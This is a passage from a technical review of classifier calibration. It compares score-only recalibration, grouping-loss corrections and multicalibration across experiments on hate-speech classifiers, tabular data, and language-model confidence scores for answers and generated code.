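5. Compare the estimated gain with the full cost of the change, including computation, replacing a model already in use and the risk that the new one fails.
6. After any correction, repeat the estimates, since a correction can make a classifier worse.

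At t = 0.4 in the running example, the original scores have an average calibration regret of 0.05 and grouping regret of 0.025. With the costs above, score-only recalibration saves €50 per patient, and correcting by clinic saves another €25. A hospital with 200 such patients a year would save €5,000 a year from the correction by clinic, which may not cover the cost of the extra labels and maintenance.

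The procedure estimates grouping regret as the midpoint between the two bounds. At t = 0.4, the bounds average 0.005 and 0.046 over both scores, so the estimate is 0.026, almost exactly the true regret. At t = 0.5, the estimate is 0.021 although the true regret is 0, so the hospital might pay for a correction that improves no decision. The hospital can avoid this by checking whether any cell average is clearly on the other side of t from its bin average. In tests on hate-speech classifiers, the estimated regret still predicted the gain from correction much better than the Brier score did.

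The scale also affects GLAR's rule of correcting only where the estimated regret exceeds 0.02. In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' experiments, a needless "yes" always has a loss of 1, so C₀ + C₁ equals 1/t. In the units used here, the 0.02 cut-off becomes 0.01 at t = 0.5 and 0.0002 at t = 0.01. A user with a low threshold would therefore correct for very small estimated differences, many of which could be noise.

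### What the bounds leave out

The bounds on regret hold for the true grouping loss, but the available estimate misses variation inside the cells and so can be too low. With an underestimate, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound can fail. In the earlier variation on the running example, patients in region B at the lower score are an even mix of younger people at 0.3 and older people at 0.7. Partitioning by clinic gives an estimated grouping loss of 0.04 at that score, and therefore an upper bound of 0.041 at t = 0.5. The actual regret is 0.05, because the older patients, a quarter of those with this score, should get treatment and don't. The full grouping loss of 0.06 gives an upper bound of 0.058.

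*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) introduced estimators of grouping loss and regret that approach the true values as the data grow. Using these estimators to decide which questions a language model should pass to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues derived their results only for two classes and two actions. With more classes, the user should still choose the action with the lowest expected cost, but *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that no simple threshold determines the choice. For example, a doctor choosing between two drugs and no treatment has to compare three expected costs, each depending on several probabilities, so a single distance |c − t| no longer describes how close the decision is.

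The bounds also assume that the same costs apply to every case. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) lets costs differ between cases and defines regret as the sum of the costs of the wrong decisions. In content moderation, for example, a wrong decision should cost more when all ten annotators agree on the label than when they split six to four.

In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 0.40, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 0.038.

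If the bank knows the amount, it can calculate the threshold for each payment, but the error in the score may depend on the amount. Zadrozny and Elkan warned in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) that costs and probabilities are generally not independent. Suppose half the payments with a score of 0.1 are for $10 and have a true fraud probability of 0.18, while the other half are for $1,000 and have a probability of 0.02. The score is calibrated, but the bank would refuse every $1,000 payment, losing about $19 each time on average. Recalibrating separately for small and large payments would correct these decisions.

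## How the methods compare in experiments

### Decisions about hate speech

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested nine corrections on six pretrained hate-speech classifiers and 14 datasets. They measured how much each correction improved decisions about which texts to flag, using 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They set the thresholds by varying the penalties for false positives and false negatives.

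Five of the corrections use only the score: isotonic regression, Platt scaling, histogram binning and two newer methods, Scaling-Binning and Meta-Cal. The other four also use the text's embedding. GLAR recalibrates within regions of the embedding space. Another method refits the classifier's last layer, learning new weights for the step from embedding to score. The last two are forms of stacking, in which a random forest or a set of boosted trees learns to predict the label from the embedding and the old score. Stacking and refitting can give different outputs to texts that had the same score, without first sorting the texts into cells.

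Isotonic regression improved decisions more than any other score-only method and was at least ten times faster. The newer methods could not have done much better, because no function of the score can improve on an accurate calibration curve.

Stacking and refitting the last layer improved decisions further, but stacking with boosted trees took about 10 million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR took much less computing time than stacking but improved decisions less, probably in part because of its coarse regions and its fallback to isotonic regression.

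The experiment also tested whether estimated regret predicts the gain from a correction. The table gives r², the share of the variation in gains explained by a linear fit on each estimate.

| Gain | Estimate used to predict it | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression over the original scores | Calibration regret | 0.88 |
| Methods that use the embedding, over isotonic regression | Grouping regret | about 0.5 |
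| The same | Calibration error, Brier score or AUC | at most 0.1 |
| Refitting the last layer, over the original scores | Calibration regret plus grouping regret | 0.83 |
| The same | Calibration regret alone | 0.6 |
| The same | Calibration error, Brier score or AUC | at most 0.2 |

Grouping regret is the weaker predictor because it is only the midpoint between two bounds. The actual gains were usually larger than the estimates, which is consistent with the grouping loss estimate missing variation inside the regions.

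All the texts came from one kind of task. Every correction started from the same embedding, so the experiment does not show how much a user could gain by fine-tuning the whole network, which could recover distinctions that the embedding has lost. Refitting and stacking have no calibration guarantee, so a user who needs one has to recalibrate the outputs with labels that neither method has used.

### Worst-group error after ordinary training

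Hansen and colleagues measured calibration in the worst-calibrated group instead of the quality of decisions. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, mostly from attributes such as race, sex and age or from words in the text, and excluded groups with less than 0.5% of the cases.

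They compared the original classifier with isotonic regression, Platt scaling, temperature scaling and two multicalibration methods: the step-by-step algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and a 2023 family of algorithms by Nika Haghtalab and others that treats multicalibration as a game between two players. The table shows the smooth calibration error of the worst group for eight classifiers. The first six predict outcomes in MEPS, a US survey of medical care with about 10,000 cases. The other two are DistilBERT, a small language model that detects toxic comments, and ResNet-56, a neural network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

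| Classifier | Original | Isotonic regression | Step-by-step | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
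| DistilBERT, comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

No correction clearly helped the neural network, the random forest or logistic regression on MEPS. The neural network's apparent improvement, from 0.086 to 0.076, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The same was true on most of the tabular data: no correction clearly helped these classifiers. The exception was HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered their worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07.

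On MEPS, the step-by-step algorithm has the same error and accuracy (83.5%) whichever classifier it starts from. Its best setting probably assigned all the training data to the correction, so the original classifier had no influence. In that case, the algorithm amounts to a new model built from the groups. It is more accurate than naive Bayes (71.4%) but less accurate than the neural network (86.4%).

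On images and text, the step-by-step algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest drop, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision transformer that detects tumours in tissue images. Isotonic regression lowered it in four of the six, and on toxic comments it did better than both multicalibration algorithms. On the Amazon reviews, isotonic regression was less effective than the step-by-step algorithm, but it reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points rather than 1.9.

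Holding out labeled data for multicalibration leaves less for training the classifier. Hansen and colleagues varied the share they held out from 5% to 100% on the tabular data. For the neural network on HMDA, worst-group error was lowest with 40% held out, but accuracy was highest with 10%, about two percentage points above its level at 40%. Using the same data for both training and multicalibration occasionally worked, but on a credit default dataset it raised the worst-group error of many classifiers by 0.05 to 0.1.

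Multicalibration also needs tuning, unlike isotonic regression, which has no settings to tune. Trying all the settings for one tabular classifier took one to two hours with 100,000 calibration cases, and the best setting varied by dataset and classifier.

### Why training alone can multicalibrate a network

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising the average loss must often produce calibrated scores within groups if the network is large enough, even though training makes no reference to groups. The result covers every group that a small network with k nodes can recognise from the input and the score. For each such group, the average of label minus score, multiplied by the group's share of all cases, must have an absolute value of at most γ.

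The proof uses the fact that a large network can contain a small one:

1. Suppose a network with n nodes violates the requirement for some group. Shifting the scores of that group lowers the squared error by more than γ².
2. A network with n + k + 2 nodes can represent the shifted score, because it can contain both the original network and the small one that recognises the group.
3. So if the original network was within ε of the lowest possible error for its size, the lowest possible error must fall by more than α = γ² − ε when k + 2 nodes are added.
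4. The lowest possible error starts at 1 or less and never rises with size. It can therefore fall by that much for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

For every other size, a network whose error is within ε of the lowest meets the requirement with γ = √(α + ε). With k = 10 and α = 0.01, there are at most 1,200 exceptional sizes, and a network that exactly minimises the error has γ = 0.1. This guarantee is weak for small groups, because a group with 5% of the cases contributes at most 0.05 and so always meets the requirement, however wrong its scores are.

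The theorem concerns the lowest error on the whole population, not the algorithms that train real networks or the effect of limited data. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". They also note that the best logistic regression may not be calibrated even overall, so the theorem does not explain why logistic regression did well on MEPS.

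However, it fits the broad pattern. The neural networks are trained to minimise the squared error or log-loss of a probability, while naive Bayes and support vector machines, which Hansen and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated, are not.

### Noise in worst-group measurements

The largest error among many groups may be mostly noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that takes this into account, which Tax and colleagues later used to evaluate MCGrad. For each group, let D be the largest gap between the sum of the labels and the sum of the scores over any interval of scores, divided by the number of cases in the group. If the scores are correct, D is typically about 1.6 times the noise level

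σ = √(Σ f(1 − f)) / n,

where n is the number of cases in the group. With scores around 0.5, σ is 0.005 for 10,000 cases but 0.16 for ten, so a perfectly calibrated group of ten can easily appear to be off by 0.2. The proposed measure is the largest value of D × σ₀/σ over all groups, where σ₀ is the noise level for the whole population.

Guy and colleagues tested this on 134,094 Californian households, using boosted trees to predict which owned a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups automatically, some with as few as ten households.

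| Measure | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| D for all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Largest weighted D of any group | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest unweighted D of any group | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Isotonic regression raised the unweighted maximum, but this is weak evidence that it made calibration worse. A group as small as the worst one would have a D of about 0.2 even with perfect scores, and taking the largest of 1,000 values raises the figure further. The weighted measure fell by more than two thirds. The remaining 0.017 is about six standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be noise and probably reflects errors in particular groups that recalibrating on the score alone cannot remove.

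The weighting gives small groups less influence. If a group has 1% of the cases and a similar mix of scores, its σ is ten times σ₀, so an error of 0.1 counts as 0.01. The weighting works for finding the most certain errors, but not for protecting every group equally.

Hansen and colleagues set a minimum group size instead of weighting groups by noise. On MEPS, that minimum of 0.5% of the cases is only about 50 people, and only some of them are in the test set. The worst-group errors of about 0.08 may therefore include a good deal of noise, which would make an improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 harder to see.

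### Correcting with incomplete labels

Every method that corrects groups depends on labels, but sometimes only some of the data is labeled. For example, a hospital may have a list of patients with a confirmed diagnosis and many more records from patients who may or may not have the disease. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) show how to estimate a score's errors from such data if the overall share of positives is known.

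Suppose 20% of all patients have the disease, and 10% of the confirmed patients fall in a particular cell. Then 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of all patients have the disease and are in the cell. If 5% of the unlabelled patients fall in the cell, the true rate there is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so an average score of 0.3 is 0.1 too low.

The method depends on the assumed share of positives. If the hospital used 25% instead of 20%, it would estimate the cell's rate at 0.5 and double the correction. The confirmed patients must also be a random sample of everyone with the disease, which they aren't if doctors mostly diagnose severe cases.

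Futami and Ishida used four of the tabular datasets from Hansen and colleagues, with six kinds of classifier and ten random repetitions. Correcting classifiers trained on complete labels did not always reduce the multicalibration error, even when the correction also used complete labels, partly because the error was already small. Classifiers trained on incomplete labels started with larger errors, which left more room for improvement. Platt scaling did well on images and text, especially on overall calibration.

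Estimates based on confirmed positives and unlabelled cases were close to those based on complete labels. But Futami and Ishida created the incomplete data by hiding labels, so they knew how the labels had gone missing, which a hospital usually would not know.

### Confidence scores of language models

In language models, correcting by region or group has given clearer gains. Chen and colleagues compared one isotonic regression for all questions with reconfidencing, which fits a separate regression in each of eight regions. They tested 17 combinations of model, confidence score and topic, fitting on half of the roughly 10,000 questions per topic and testing on the other half. The table shows three cases that used SelfCheckGPT, a confidence score that measures how far repeated answers agree.

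| Model, topic and correction | Brier score | Calibration loss | Estimated grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, composers: original | 0.2417 | 0.0384 | 0.0095 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2027 | 0.0018 | 0.0114 |
| Reconfidencing | 0.1898 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| LLaMA-7B, composers: original | 0.5867 | 0.2556 | 0.0467 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3394 | 0.0016 | 0.0883 |
| Reconfidencing | 0.2706 | 0.0045 | 0.0093 |
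| LLaMA-13B, founders: original | 0.7047 | 0.4071 | 0.0023 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3022 | 0.0010 | 0.0131 |
| Reconfidencing | 0.2932 | 0.0056 | 0.0021 |

For Mistral-7B's answers about composers, isotonic regression removed most of the calibration loss, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.0095 to 0.0114. This can happen because isotonic regression merges scores. Reconfidencing then reduced the estimate to zero.

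The grouping loss estimate of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimator divides the same embeddings with a decision tree. Reconfidencing therefore removes exactly the kind of variation that the estimator can find. The Brier score is a fairer test, and it fell by 0.0129, close to the combined fall of 0.0119 in the two estimated losses.

Reconfidencing had a lower Brier score than isotonic regression in all 17 combinations, by between 0.0004 and 0.075, with a median of 0.0095. Its calibration loss was higher in 13 of them, by at most 0.0061. Each region's curve is fitted to about 625 labels instead of 5,000, so some extra noise is expected.

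Reconfidencing made the Brier score worse on the two sets of open-ended questions. The estimated grouping loss on these sets was already zero after isotonic regression, so recalibrating within regions had little to remove.

### Topics and reasoning traces

Regions from embeddings are hard to interpret, but multicalibration can instead use groups that people define. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied this approach to hallucination in four language models and reports lower squared error than standard calibration on every dataset. One of its two best methods guaranteed only multiaccuracy.

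Grouping by topic misses some errors. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second language model read each reasoning trace and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered questions about computer security. After multicalibration by topic, 87 of its answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, and 74.7% of them were correct. Accuracy was only 50% for the 34 answers where several plausible answers came up in the reasoning, compared with 90.6% for the other 53. At this confidence level, the split explains a grouping loss of about 0.037 after subtracting noise. Fedorova and colleagues chose the example as an illustration,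 so it may not be typical.

The next experiment compared Brier scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and on TriviaQA and PopQA, which contain factual questions.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
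| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. The improvement over histogram binning was 0.025 to 0.046. Binning removes most of the calibration loss, so most of this improvement must come from reducing grouping loss.

On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both kinds of group together. They also improved calibration within topics, although the correction did not use the topics. At confidences above 90%, for example, histogram binning was overconfident about answers with uncertain reasoning in all six MMLU topics shown, so one correction could help in all of them.

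Adding groups does not guarantee a lower Brier score. Fedorova and colleagues prove only that new groups cannot help unless they expose errors the existing groups miss. Their scores also require labelled questions from the area of use, and reasoning traces could become less informative if models learned not to show uncertainty in them.

### Confidence in generated code

For code, a language model's confidence should match the chance that its program works. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested multicalibration with three open-weight models and three benchmarks, grouping the programs by complexity, length and programming language. They report the Brier skill score, which is

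1 − (Brier score) / (r(1 − r)),

where r is the share of programs that work. A score of 0 is no better than giving every program the average success rate, and 1 is perfect. Multicalibration improved the skill score by 1.03 over the model's raw token probabilities and by 0.37 over standard calibration. If half the programs worked, an improvement of 0.37 would lower the Brier score by about 0.09. This is much more than for the question-answering tasks, probably because success rates differ widely between programming languages and levels of difficulty.

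Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, studied 14 models that repair bugs, fix security flaws or revise code after a reviewer's comments. They compared Platt scaling fitted to all cases together with Platt scaling fitted separately to each cluster of cases with similar embeddings. Separate scaling gave a lower calibration error, most clearly for revising code after a reviewer's comments and less so for the two repair tasks.

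Lin and colleagues also tried a different score, the probability of the model's least certain token. In every task, it was a better starting point for recalibration than the average over all tokens. A wrong edit often depends on a few tokens, and averaging them with hundreds of easy ones hides their uncertainty. A more informative score can reduce grouping loss before any correction, although the experiments measured only calibration error. Lin and colleagues did not test isotonic regression or histogram binning, which they expected to overfit on small benchmarks.

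*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* reports more mixed results from over 24 million of real users' interactions in code editors. The label was whether the developer accepted the suggestion. A single Platt scaling for all users did not consistently make the confidence more useful. Calibrating separately for each user could help, but only with enough data on that user. Acceptance is an imperfect label, because a developer can accept code that later fails.

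### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies use different measures, and a correction can improve one without affecting another. Suppose regions A and B are equally large and have the same mix of scores, but every score is 0.1 too high in A and 0.2 too high in B. Score-only recalibration lowers every score by 0.15, which reduces the worst-group error from 0.2 to 0.05 but leaves the grouping loss at 0.0025. This is how isotonic regression can match multicalibration in the results of Hansen and colleagues without lowering grouping loss.

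Recalibration can also greatly reduce worst-group error while barely changing the Brier score. If a score is correct except in a group with 1% of the cases, where it is 0.1 too low, correcting that group removes the worst-group error but lowers the Brier score by only 0.0001. Decisions change only if the correction moves a score across the threshold.

The original scores also differ in quality. Hansen and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same population and label that they tested, so training had already removed many errors. SelfCheckGPT's scores measure agreement between answers and were not trained to predict whether the answers were right. The hate-speech classifiers were pretrained and could be given texts unlike their training data. A correction has more errors to fix in these two cases, where the theorem about loss minimisation does not apply.

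The choice of groups matters because a correction can only use the information the groups carry. Race, sex and age are usually among a tabular classifier's inputs, so training can already take them into account. In Fedorova and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning traces added information that the confidence score did not already include. Chen and colleagues used regions from a tree that searched the embeddings for differences in accuracy, so the regions were likely to differ in accuracy.

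Data size affects both how well recalibration works and how well its effect can be measured. Hansen and colleagues saw the clearest gains on large image and text datasets, and Chen and colleagues saw them on topics with thousands of questions. Both found little or no benefit on some datasets of 10,000 cases or fewer. Errors that look like noise in a small test set can also become detectable in a larger one. That may be one reason Tax and colleagues found large improvements on tabular data, where they had up to 3.2 million cases and many automatically generated groups.

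Finally, the measured gain depends on the baseline. For LLaMA-7B's answers about composers, reconfidencing lowered the Brier score by 0.316 compared with the original scores, but by only 0.069 compared with isotonic regression. Most of the 0.316 is calibration loss that any good method using only the scores would remove.

A claim about grouping loss therefore needs at least isotonic regression or histogram binning as a baseline, and stacking is a harder baseline to beat. Of the experiments in this section, only those of Perez-Lebel and colleagues compare a region-based correction, GLAR, with stacking and with refitting the last layer. Stacking and refitting both did better than GLAR. Fedorova and colleagues used reasoning traces as groups, though they could have trained a new scoring model on them instead. They preferred groups because multicalibration preserves calibration within each topic,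 whereas a new model would need recalibrating by topic. Their experiments do not show which approach would have had the lower Brier score.
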